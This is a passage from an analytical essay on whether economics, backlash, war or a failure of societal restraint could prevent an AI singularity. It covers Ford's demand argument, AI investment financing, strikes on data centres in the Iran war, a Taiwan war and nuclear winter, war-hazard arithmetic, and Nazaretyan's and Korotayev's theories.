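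The outcome therefore depends on whether the owners will spend the extra 25. When Ford defended his argument in an online discussion, one reader replied that machines need fuel, materials and spare parts, and that whoever buys these spends money just as a consumer does. Others said that dividends and taxes on the owners could give unemployed people an income. Ford answered that supplies for machines are only an intermediate cost. The steel General Motors buys counts towards national output when somebody buys the car, and businesses invest because they expect to sell to people eventually.

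Ford is right about the steel, but national accounts count a new data centre as final spending in the year it is built, whether or not it ever earns a profit. Owners can also want things other than sales to a mass market, such as longer lives, prestige or military power. The Soviet Union, for example, built its bomb without any consumer demand for it. Ford says in a footnote that an economy where something other than consumer demand drives production would be a planned economy, no longer a market one. That may be a bad outcome, but it doesn't stop the technology.

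Ford's order of events now looks doubtful as well. He expected machines to take over most routine jobs long before they became truly intelligent. In 2026 robots still don't drive most trucks or stock most shelves, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, AI could begin to improve itself before most workers have lost their wages.

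So far, demand has held up even as workers' share of income has fallen. The *International Business Times* reported in December that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. That share has drifted down since about 1970, so AI can't be the main cause. In the same quarter the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, and Axios reported that both consumer spending and AI investment had been stronger than first estimated. The four big technology companies spent over $210 billion on capital investment, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. This is what we would expect if the reply to Ford is right, but a fall of a few percentage points is a weak test of a theory about mass unemployment.

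Ford's point that investors need to expect buyers holds up better. In November 2025, when Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of new computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion in loans that Anthropic's future payments are meant to repay. Lenders were nervous enough that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders charged 5.75 per cent on most of that $30 billion and 8.5 per cent on another $4.5 billion that had no such guarantee. Anthropic's revenue passed $47 billion by May, which made the loans look sound. If businesses had stopped buying from Anthropic, Broadcom would have had to pay for its own customer's purchases.

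Capital spending by the largest technology companies has been growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by only about 23 per cent, which leaves the industry less room for error, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI also calculates that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power every year only if total AI investment more than doubled annually. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $16 trillion by 2031, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Slower investment growth would not halt progress, since chips would keep improving and companies could go on training new models. This limit on investment would also apply in a world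 without poverty, because it depends on how fast the world economy can grow.

### Lost Einsteins

Poverty wastes a lot of talent, even in rich countries. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, linked the patent records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax data. Children whose parents were in the top 1 per cent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. Differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap. Contact with inventors mattered a great deal, and children who grew up around people working in one field of technology tended to patent in that field. The economists called the missing inventors "lost Einsteins" and estimated that America would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white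 men from rich ones.

The loss also occurs between countries. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish about a third fewer mathematics papers than those from rich countries with the same scores.

Standard growth theory implies that these losses slow technology down. In a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s,

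new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ is below 1 if ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. With φ below 1, steady progress requires ever more researchers. Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up their historical rate of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In such a world, every child who could have become a researcher and didn't makes progress a little slower.

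The model changes if AI does the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R becomes C × A, and

new ideas per year = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

The equation no longer includes human researchers, and the outcome now depends on whether λ and φ add up to more than 1. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, even with no new chips, and progress accelerates. With a sum of 0.8, the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent at each doubling, and progress fades unless companies keep adding chips. This is Chalmers's question about proportionality in economic terms, and nobody has measured the exponents well enough to answer it.

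Talent lost to poverty and inequality matters much less to the speed of AI progress now than it would have twenty years ago. Quadrupling the number of inventors would take a generation of better schools, while the capacity to run AI agents quadruples in about eleven months at its current pace. The comparison is fair only for work that agents can do, and people still choose most research directions. But according to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month, so the share of research that depends on scarce people is probably falling quickly.

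### Backlash

Ford also predicted a "war on technology", in which frightened workers would join unions and press governments to restrict automation, though he expected this to slow technical progress only somewhat. Parts of his forecast have come true. In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment. US employers cited AI as a reason for nearly 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In February 2026, the payments company Block said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made a much smaller company possible.

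In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned.

People can act on this unease locally by opposing data centres. Nearby residents object to noise, water use and rising electricity bills, and a town council can refuse a building permit whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large complex called Project Blue. The developer then went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits.

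Local opposition has had little effect on the total because, as Tucson shows, a company can usually build somewhere else or pay more to win approval. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of the electricity its data centres use and to stop asking for local property tax breaks, which makes each site more expensive but easier to approve. The $98 billion also includes the full value of projects that were only delayed. Fitzgerald's figures for the third quarter of 2026 still set a record. Fitzgerald does report that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, but the reason was that other companies delivered capacity late.

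Seventy-two per cent of recent AI computing power is in the United States, so an act of Congress restricting AI could slow it more than every town council together. Chinese companies might then catch up, though they would start with far fewer chips. Such a law would be active prevention in Chalmers's sense, and the pressure for it would come from American voters worried about their jobs and bills. People in extreme poverty have a much stronger complaint about how the world spends its money, but almost none of them can vote in the countries where companies are building AI.

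## Could a war stop a singularity before it happens?

Vernor Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes a future in which software problems prevent a singularity. Large software projects fail however much money goes into them, so customers stop asking for faster computers that nobody can program properly. Manufacturers slow down, materials research stagnates for lack of better computers, and human-level AI never arrives. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he had offered a half-joking law to explain it: the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same gain as the last.

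Vinge described three futures that might follow. In A Return to MADness, nations under environmental stress return to nuclear confrontation and mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Deterrence then fails on one "bad afternoon". According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, the survivors fall back to a Stone Age existence and slowly die out. In The Golden Age, which is close to Gunther Stent's vision, the population settles peacefully at about 3 billion and everyone lives well. In The Wheel of Time, civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering, because huge disasters happen sooner or later even with the best planning. Vinge found this future much more plausible than the Golden Age.

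In this talk, nuclear war comes after the singularity has failed to happen and doesn't cause that failure. If anything, the failure contributes to the war, since the foundation's summary adds that a singularity might have cured the environmental stress that leads to it. The 2005 talk is closer to the claim that war could stop a singularity, because Vinge listed catastrophe there as a reason, separate from software failure, why a singularity might not happen.

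In both talks Vinge called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, and Vinge (2010) repeated the phrase. The foundation's summary omits "non-catastrophic", which makes the claim much stronger. Someone who gave catastrophe a 60 per cent chance, a singularity 30 per cent and everything else 10 per cent could agree with what Vinge wrote. He ranked a singularity above the Golden Age but did not compare its likelihood with that of nuclear war. Like Chalmers's "absent defeaters", his qualification does not specify how likely disaster is.

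The Age of Failed Dreams looks unlikely now that AI speeds up its own development. But nuclear weapons still exist, so the 2005 scenario, in which a war interrupts AI research that would otherwise have succeeded, remains possible. Most wars would not interrupt AI research, and some have advanced it.

### How war built the computer

I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, spent the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. British engineers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, for that work. The US Army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate firing tables for artillery. Its engineers finished it too late for the war, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

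The Cold War brought much more money. In the 1950s the US Air Force commissioned SAGE, a network of giant computers that tracked aircraft by radar. The historian Paul Edwards writes in *The Closed World* (1996) that SAGE and a guidance computer for the B-52 bomber brought in more than half of IBM's computing revenue that decade. The integrated circuit, the ancestor of today's AI chips, also depended on government customers at first. The economist John Tilton found that in 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit American companies made, at an average price of about $50, mostly for missiles and the Apollo programme. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and private customers were buying most of the circuits. The Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, founded in response to Sputnik, paid for much of the early AI research at American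 universities.

Nobody knows how long computers would have taken to develop in a peaceful century. Businesses and scientists also wanted fast calculation, and might have paid for it later. But the history makes it hard to argue that war and advanced computing cannot coexist.

The countries that gained had laboratories that bombs couldn't reach, and most of the gain came from preparing for a war that the superpowers never fought directly. By contrast, the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941, but the government declined to pay for an electronic successor, and an Allied air raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943.

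Vinge expected military rivalry to keep advancing technology. In 2005 he imagined a very sudden singularity as "the chaotic climax of a military arms race", and in 2007 he thought, with regret, that an arms race might be the most likely route to cheap spaceflight. But armies now matter less as customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud computing project worth $9 billion over several years, while Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. A new arms race could still bring in more government money, but AI development no longer depends on it as the integrated circuit did in 1962.

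### What the war on Iran did to AI

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud computing sites in the Gulf. Amazon Web Services (AWS) acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Reuters described the attack in the Emirates as the first known time military action had disrupted a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

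Iran had chosen these targets deliberately. Its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they had struck Amazon because it serves the US military. By early August the two sides had attacked at least five data centres, one of them Iranian, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent. An insurer told CNN that data centres are essentially warehouses full of expensive equipment and that owners can do little to harden them.

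Six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Yet Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Companies spread their computing over many sites to guard against storms and cut cables, and this also protects them against drones as long as the attacker can reach only a few of the sites. Amazon's cloud business had record revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, during the war.

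The shock to energy was far larger. The International Energy Agency's March 2026 *Oil Market Report* calls it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Within two weeks, very little was getting through. Oil briefly neared $120 a barrel. CBS News' *Oil prices inch back up as Iran and its Houthi allies escalate* reports that in late November tankers averaged 11 recorded crossings a day, compared with 50 before the war, and that exports from the Gulf were still only a little over half their prewar level.

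This had little effect on American data centres, because the United States generates hardly any of its electricity from oil. Chip factories seemed more exposed, since they need helium and about a third of the world's supply comes from Qatar, as a by-product of natural gas. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted that the AI investment boom would continue despite the shortage. Spot prices for helium more than doubled, but chip factories avoided a shortage because manufacturers had long-term contracts and found other suppliers, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. The big technology companies then invested a record amount in the third quarter.

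AI might have grown somewhat faster in a year of peace. Insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, and the Gulf states, which had hoped to become the world's third AI centre after the United States and China, now have to persuade foreign companies that data centres there will be safe. But most AI computing power is in the United States, out of range of Iranian drones. Poor households were less protected, and in March the IEA warned that families in India and East Africa could lose the bottled gas they cook with. A war can evidently make poverty worse while barely affecting AI, which counts against the obstacle claim.

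### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be a much more serious test. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that losing Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in AI systems, by 62 per cent. It also estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output, assuming that the fighting stays in Asia and the Pacific and nobody uses nuclear weapons. When the analysts published these estimates in February, they did not think war was imminent but judged that the risk was rising.

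China could disrupt Taiwan's chip exports without invading, by blockading the island or sending customs officers to inspect every ship. An invasion that spared the factories could still halt production if the attackers cut off their power and data cables, or if engineers refused to work under bombardment. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that governments released 400 million barrels of oil from emergency reserves in March, but there is no comparable reserve of advanced chips. A company that changes supplier also has to alter and re-certify its designs, and Chatham House expects alternative sources to take decades to build up.

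These figures describe a loss of new chips, while those already in data centres would keep running, so the effect on AI is smaller than it first appears. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and the total grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace. In a peaceful year the industry would add 150 units and finish with 250. If 62 per cent of the new chips were lost, it would add 57 and finish with 157. At the normal pace it would have reached 157 in about six months, so a year of war would delay hardware growth by about half a year.

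That is probably too optimistic. Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so AI could lose far more than 62 per cent of its supply. If it lost all of it, the total would stay at 100 and each year without Taiwan would mean a full year's delay. A stock market crash could also cut off the loans that pay for data centres. Bloomberg Economics warns that its model may understate this danger, because American markets and investment depend so heavily on optimism about AI.

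Programmers and the AI systems themselves could still improve the software, however. If the exponents in Charles Jones's growth model add up to more than 1, the 100 units might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Otherwise progress would fade until new factories open. The governments at war would also have strong reasons to use the remaining chips for AI rather than for phones and cars. The loss of Taiwan could plausibly delay a singularity by several years, but it would prevent one only if the world were unable or unwilling to rebuild the factories.

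### Nuclear war and the chance of recovery

Only a nuclear war between great powers looks capable of ending AI research for generations. A war between the United States and Russia could destroy much of the United States, which holds nearly three-quarters of recent AI computing power. The larger danger to people elsewhere is nuclear winter. Burning cities send up soot, which rain can't wash out once it reaches the stratosphere. If enough soot gets that high, it blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail.

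Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve to death after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan, assuming that countries stop trading food. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that world maize production would fall by about 80 per cent in the worst case and by 7 per cent after a smaller regional war.

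Vinge was sceptical of the original nuclear winter research of the 1980s, and scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. The cooling depends on how much soot the fires make and how high it rises. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet much. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel in the burning city. A 2025 review by a committee of the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage from the explosions to the effects on the food supply. Such uncertainty did not reassure Vinge, who thought that military planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable. He could think of no other threat in which "our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction".

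Even under the worst of these estimates, about 3 billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1960, when engineers had just invented the integrated circuit. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson concluded in 2022 that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and a few other islands could probably keep feeding themselves through a nuclear winter. But none of these places makes advanced chips, and a war that wrecked two or three of the dozen economies in the supply chain could stop chip production everywhere.

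Vinge asked whether the survivors could rebuild all this but could not answer. He wanted to know how far population and technology would fall in each turn of the Wheel of Time and how long recovery would take, and he complained that he had found few good studies. "In fact, we know almost nothing about such cycles," he wrote, except that the worst could kill everyone.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that a civilisation would probably recover even from an enormous loss of life, since survivors would still have libraries, some machines and the knowledge that industry is possible. He notes that Hiroshima regained its old population in little more than a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and a ruined planet would have no outside help. MacAskill's main worry is that the first industrial revolution burned the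 most accessible coal and might have left too little for a second.

If MacAskill is right, even a nuclear war might only postpone a singularity. Chalmers allowed centuries for people to build human-level AI, so a society that needed 150 years to recover could still meet his deadline. It would not need to become peaceful or prosperous first. War would prevent a singularity for good only if it killed everyone, left the world permanently pre-industrial, or recurred often enough to interrupt every recovery.

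### How likely is war to come first?

The chance that a war ends AI progress before a singularity depends on how dangerous each year is and on how many years remain. Let h be the chance, in any one year, of a war that ends AI progress. If h stays the same, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is

(1 − h)^T

If h is 1 per cent, that gives 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, for two years. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, so the table also includes lower and higher values.

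| Yearly chance h | 2 years | 10 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 0.25% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 94% | 74% | 30% |

The two lowest values roughly match published estimates. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on nuclear weapons, and forecasters with good track records, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median forecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over 21 years, those answers amount to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long studied nuclear risk, put the yearly chance of a world war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent.

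None of these people estimated h itself. The true h should be lower than the chance of a war that kills 10 million people, because such a war could happen in South Asia without damaging any AI laboratory in California. But the estimates were made before the war on Iran and the record number of conflicts in 2025, and there have been too few nuclear wars to test such forecasts. A value of 1 per cent is therefore on the high side of these estimates, though not absurdly so.

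Vinge's forecast shows how much the remaining time matters. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 he stood by those dates. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the world of 1993 had about a 69 per cent chance of reaching 2030 without a war that ended AI progress. In December 2026, with four years of his period left, the chance is about 96 per cent. Both calculations use the same h, so the difference comes entirely from the 33 years that have passed.

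The same reasoning works when nobody knows the date of a singularity. Suppose that such a war and a singularity each have a constant chance of arriving, so that each has an average waiting time. The chance that war comes first is then approximately

wait for singularity ÷ (wait for singularity + wait for war)

If the yearly chance of the war is 1 per cent, the average wait for it is 100 years. If the average wait for a singularity is 500 years, in line with Scott Aaronson's guess in 2008, the probability that war comes first is 500/600, or 83 per cent. The argument that war will come first is then fairly strong, and anyone who accepted that timetable would be right to treat war as the main obstacle. If the average wait for a singularity is three years, in line with the AI Futures Project's timetable, the probability falls to 3/103, or about 3 per cent, and the argument is weak.

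The project's forecast for 2027 is not for superintelligence, so ten years may be a fairer test than two. At 1 per cent a year, the chance that war intervenes in that time is 10 per cent. A war over Taiwan would add to the danger by delaying a singularity. If the wait grew from two years to seven, the chance of getting there would fall from 98 to 93 per cent, even if the annual risk stayed the same. After a war between two nuclear powers, that risk would very likely be higher.

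A constant h is in fact the weakest assumption in all of this. States may become more willing to fight as a singularity approaches, because they fear what a rival could do with superintelligence, and one of them might attack a rival's AI programme to keep it from finishing. The Iranian strikes have already made data centres a normal target. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and doubled every year, it would be 16 per cent in the fifth year, and the chance of getting through all five would be

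0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.72

With h fixed at 1 per cent, it would be 95 per cent. Five years of rising danger would be about as risky as 33 years at that fixed rate, which would cancel most of the advantage of a short timetable.

The doubling is hypothetical, and h could instead fall if governments saw the danger and agreed on limits. But the two quantities in the formula are probably not independent. A government that believed Aaronson's estimate in 2008 had no reason to fight over AI, but one that believes a rival will have superhuman researchers in 2027 may think it has only months to act. That belief can raise h even if the forecast is wrong.

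## Do societies destroy themselves when technology outruns restraint?

The Russian psychologist Akop Nazaretyan proposed that a society's danger to itself depends on how powerful its technology is and on how well its values and institutions restrain people from misusing it. If he was right, the yearly chance of a ruinous war rises whenever technology improves faster than restraint, and an intelligence explosion would improve technology faster than anything in history.

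### Power and restraint

Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, called this rule the law of techno-humanitarian balance, although he acknowledged that its universality was still hypothetical. He expressed it in two equations:

S_i = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

S_e = g(T, …)

In the first, S_i is internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making. R is the quality of its cultural restraint and T is its technological power. More restraint makes the society safer, and more power makes it less safe unless restraint grows too. Nazaretyan did not specify the functions.

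The second equation covers external sustainability, a society's ability to withstand outside shocks such as droughts, earthquakes and invaders. This ability rises with technology. For example, natural disasters tend to cost advanced countries more money than poor ones but kill fewer of their people. As technology improves, a society has less to fear from nature and more to fear from its own leaders and crowds, so Nazaretyan expected man-made crises to make up a growing share of all crises.

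A society can also have more restraint than it needs. Nazaretyan's example was Confucian China, which he considered stable to the point of stagnation. His example of too little restraint was a tribe of mountain hunters who got hold of American carbines during the Vietnam War. They wiped out the game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. But he got the story second-hand, and the nearby war could explain the tribe's disappearance without any theory of restraint.

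### Small victorious wars

Nazaretyan argued that people at first become less careful as their weapons improve, which makes the balance between technology and restraint harder to keep. In his account, a new technology brings quick successes, which make people feel that they can do anything and that resources will never run out. They want more, and they start looking for enemies who will put up only moderate resistance. He called this a craving for "small victorious wars". According to a political rival, Russia's interior minister wanted such a war in 1904, but the war Russia fought with Japan was large and ended in a Russian defeat.

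Excitement also makes people worse at judging complicated situations. Nazaretyan cited experiments by the psychologist Viktor Petrenko in which strong emotion reduced the number of distinctions people drew when describing the world. A leader in this state may see only an enemy where a calmer one would see a neighbour with several conflicting interests. R therefore falls just as T is rising. Suppose internal sustainability is simply R divided by T, and both start at 10, so sustainability is 1. If T doubles to 20, R must also double to keep sustainability at 1. If euphoria lowers R to 8 instead, sustainability drops to 0.4.

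Nazaretyan illustrated this with photographs of happy crowds in Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris in August 1914. Historians have since found that many people outside those crowds, especially in the countryside, greeted the war with shock or resignation. The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock provided better evidence in 1977, when they scored the complexity of the reasoning in governments' messages during international crises. The reasoning was simpler in crises that led to war, such as the one in 1914, than in crises that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis. This fits Nazaretyan's account, though leaders may write more simply because they have already decided to fight.

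### Crisis first, restraint later

Nazaretyan identified seven turning points in human history and prehistory, and thought each followed a crisis people had brought on themselves. Late Stone Age hunters, for instance, developed spear-throwers, bows and pit traps, and killed far more animals than they could eat. Many large species died out, tribes fought over what was left, and the human population fell. Some of the survivors took up farming.

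Nazaretyan told a similar story about iron. Bronze weapons were expensive, so rulers fought with small professional armies. Iron weapons were cheap enough to arm every man, and battles became so bloody that they threatened the most advanced states. Kings boasted in inscriptions of how many enemies they had killed. In the middle of the first millennium BC, thinkers such as Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates spread universal ideas of good and evil. Nazaretyan believed that this moral revolution saved these societies, and that commanders stopped treating the number of dead as a measure of success.

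The last part is doubtful. According to one ancient author, a Roman general's army had to kill at least 5,000 enemies in a single battle for him to earn a triumph, and that was centuries after Socrates. Nazaretyan's figures for later periods can be unreliable too. He wrote that the Thirty Years War killed 80 to 90 per cent of adult men in Central Europe, while historians usually estimate that the German lands lost 15 to 40 per cent of their population.

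Even if the cases are sound, they count against the prediction that humanity will solve war before it develops very powerful technology, as it does in Yefremov's fiction, where peace comes before starships. In Nazaretyan's history, the technology arrives first, and people learn to restrain themselves after it has done terrible damage. This took about five centuries with iron. It seemed much quicker with nuclear weapons, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. Nazaretyan saw such agreements as a sign that humanity had adapted in time, but they don't rule out the possibility that it survived the Cold War through luck.

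### The bloodshed ratio

If restraint generally keeps pace with technology in the societies that survive, deadlier weapons should not lead to a higher rate of killing. Nazaretyan tested this with what he called the bloodshed ratio:

bloodshed ratio = killings in a period ÷ population in that period

He counted deaths from war, political repression and everyday violence. To get a century's population, he added the numbers of people alive at its beginning, middle and end, which gives about 10.1 billion for the twentieth century. He estimated that the century's wars killed 100 to 120 million people, including indirect victims, or about 1 per cent of that population. He put the share killed by all deliberate violence at up to 4 or 5 per cent. He also wrote that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly equal numbers, which would make the total closer to 3 per cent.

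Nazaretyan concluded that the ratio had fallen unevenly over thousands of years, even as weapons improved and people lived closer together. However, the recent part of the trend depends heavily on which estimates he used. In 2009 he put the war dead of the nineteenth century at about 35 million, which made that century roughly as violent as the twentieth. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) cited Chinese historians who attribute 60 to 100 million deaths to the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion alone, and he now considered the nineteenth century several times more violent than the twentieth relative to population.

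He regarded the first decade of this century as the most peaceful on record. From 2000 to 2010, about 500,000 people a year died violently in a population of nearly seven billion, or roughly 7 per 100,000. His figures for the twentieth century imply an average of 120 to 150 per 100,000 a year.

The rate now appears slightly higher than in that peaceful decade. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 458,000 homicides in 2021. If the number was similar in 2025, adding Uppsala University's count of about 244,600 deaths from organised violence gives around 700,000 deaths among 8.2 billion people, or between 8 and 9 per 100,000. That is still far below Nazaretyan's average for the twentieth century, though his figure includes deaths from the indirect effects of war and Uppsala's does not. The increase since 2010 comes from war, as homicide seems to have become somewhat rarer, so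 people may be showing more restraint in daily life while their governments show less.

### Is war in decline?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a long decline of violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and Nazaretyan cited it in support. In 2016 the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb disputed the part about war. They studied armed conflicts over the past two thousand years and found that a few enormous ones account for a large share of the deaths. An average over several quiet decades is therefore a poor guide to the true risk, because the next huge war could kill more people than all the wars of those decades combined. Cirillo and Taleb also found that wars that kill at least 10 million people tend to come more than a century apart.

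If such wars occur at random, once a century on average, the chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has since 1945, is about 44 per cent. Luck could therefore explain the long peace almost as easily as a change in human behaviour. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from a record of wars between states since 1823. He calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

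These criticisms do not affect the evidence on homicide, which fell enormously in Europe between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. They also do not show that war is as common as ever, only that the data are not enough to tell whether it is. But Nazaretyan's hypothesis is about catastrophes, which an average can hide, since the bloodshed ratio could be at its lowest ever in the year before a nuclear war.

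### Can anyone measure restraint?

A more basic difficulty is that Nazaretyan had no independent measure of R. He could say that any society that collapsed had too little restraint for its technology and that any society that survived had enough, so the hypothesis fits every case without predicting any. He was aware of the problem and wrote that the indices and functions were still "under consideration".

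The choice of functions matters a great deal. He estimated that weapons became a million times more powerful between about 1850 and 1950. If f₂(T) is T itself, restraint had to improve a millionfold to compensate, but if f₂(T) is the number of digits in T, which rose from 1 to 7, a sevenfold improvement was enough. Nothing in the historical record shows which function is right.

Nazaretyan suggested that R might consist of the complexity of a society's organisation, its culture, and its members' thinking. Researchers could measure these before a crisis and check whether low scores predict disaster. The results might count against the hypothesis. Germany in 1933 had an elaborate state and some of the world's best universities, so it would have scored well on at least the first two measures. The third is more promising, because Suedfeld and Tetlock measured something like it. Their work suggests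 that R could become a measurable variable if somebody defined it narrowly enough.

For now, the hypothesis is a plausible warning, and the equations add little to it. People can do more damage by misusing more powerful tools, so a society that has such tools needs better ways to prevent misuse. That is hard to deny, but it does not show how much restraint superintelligence would require or whether humanity has it.

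### A curve that ends this century

Nazaretyan linked his hypothesis to a far larger pattern, in which the intervals between major transitions in the history of life and humanity keep shrinking. The economist Graeme Snooks, the physicist Alexander Panov and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had each compared these intervals. Panov's list begins with the origin of life four billion years ago and includes the successors of the first land reptiles, stone tools, farming, cities, printing and the information revolution. In Panov's calculation, each interval is about 2.67 times shorter than the one before.

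Such intervals add up to a finite total, just as the work of Chalmers's ever-faster machines ends after four years. The curve must therefore reach a date when transitions follow one another with no time in between. Nazaretyan placed it around the middle of this century. He inferred that a pattern as old as life on Earth was about to end, and in 2018 Nazaretyan, in *The Polyfurcation Century*, described three ways in which this could happen:

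- Collapse: humanity destroys itself, over a period of anything from days to millennia, and the Earth eventually becomes as lifeless as the moon.
- Stagnation: people retreat into virtual reality, and civilisation stops developing and slowly decays.
- Greater complexity: intelligence spreads beyond the Earth, probably after merging with machines.

He did not think even the third would be idyllic, because it would radically change human minds and bodies. In his view, the outcome depends on whether restraint catches up with technology in the next few decades.

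The sociologist Andrey Korotayev examined the mathematics and found that the date was wrong. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, pointed out that Panov's own calculation gave 2004, that Snooks had not calculated a date, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the curve for an exponential, which has no singular point. He then fitted the data himself. For the list Kurzweil used, he obtained

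transitions per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. The formula gives about one transition per century in 1829 and one per thousand years in AD 29. Panov's list, compiled from entirely different sources, gave a nearly identical curve that ends in 2027.

Korotayev thought technological change would stop accelerating and slow down around those dates, rather than become infinite, because a similar curve for world population had already failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that the population had been growing along a curve that would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth began to depart from the curve in the early 1970s, and there are now about 8.3 billion people.

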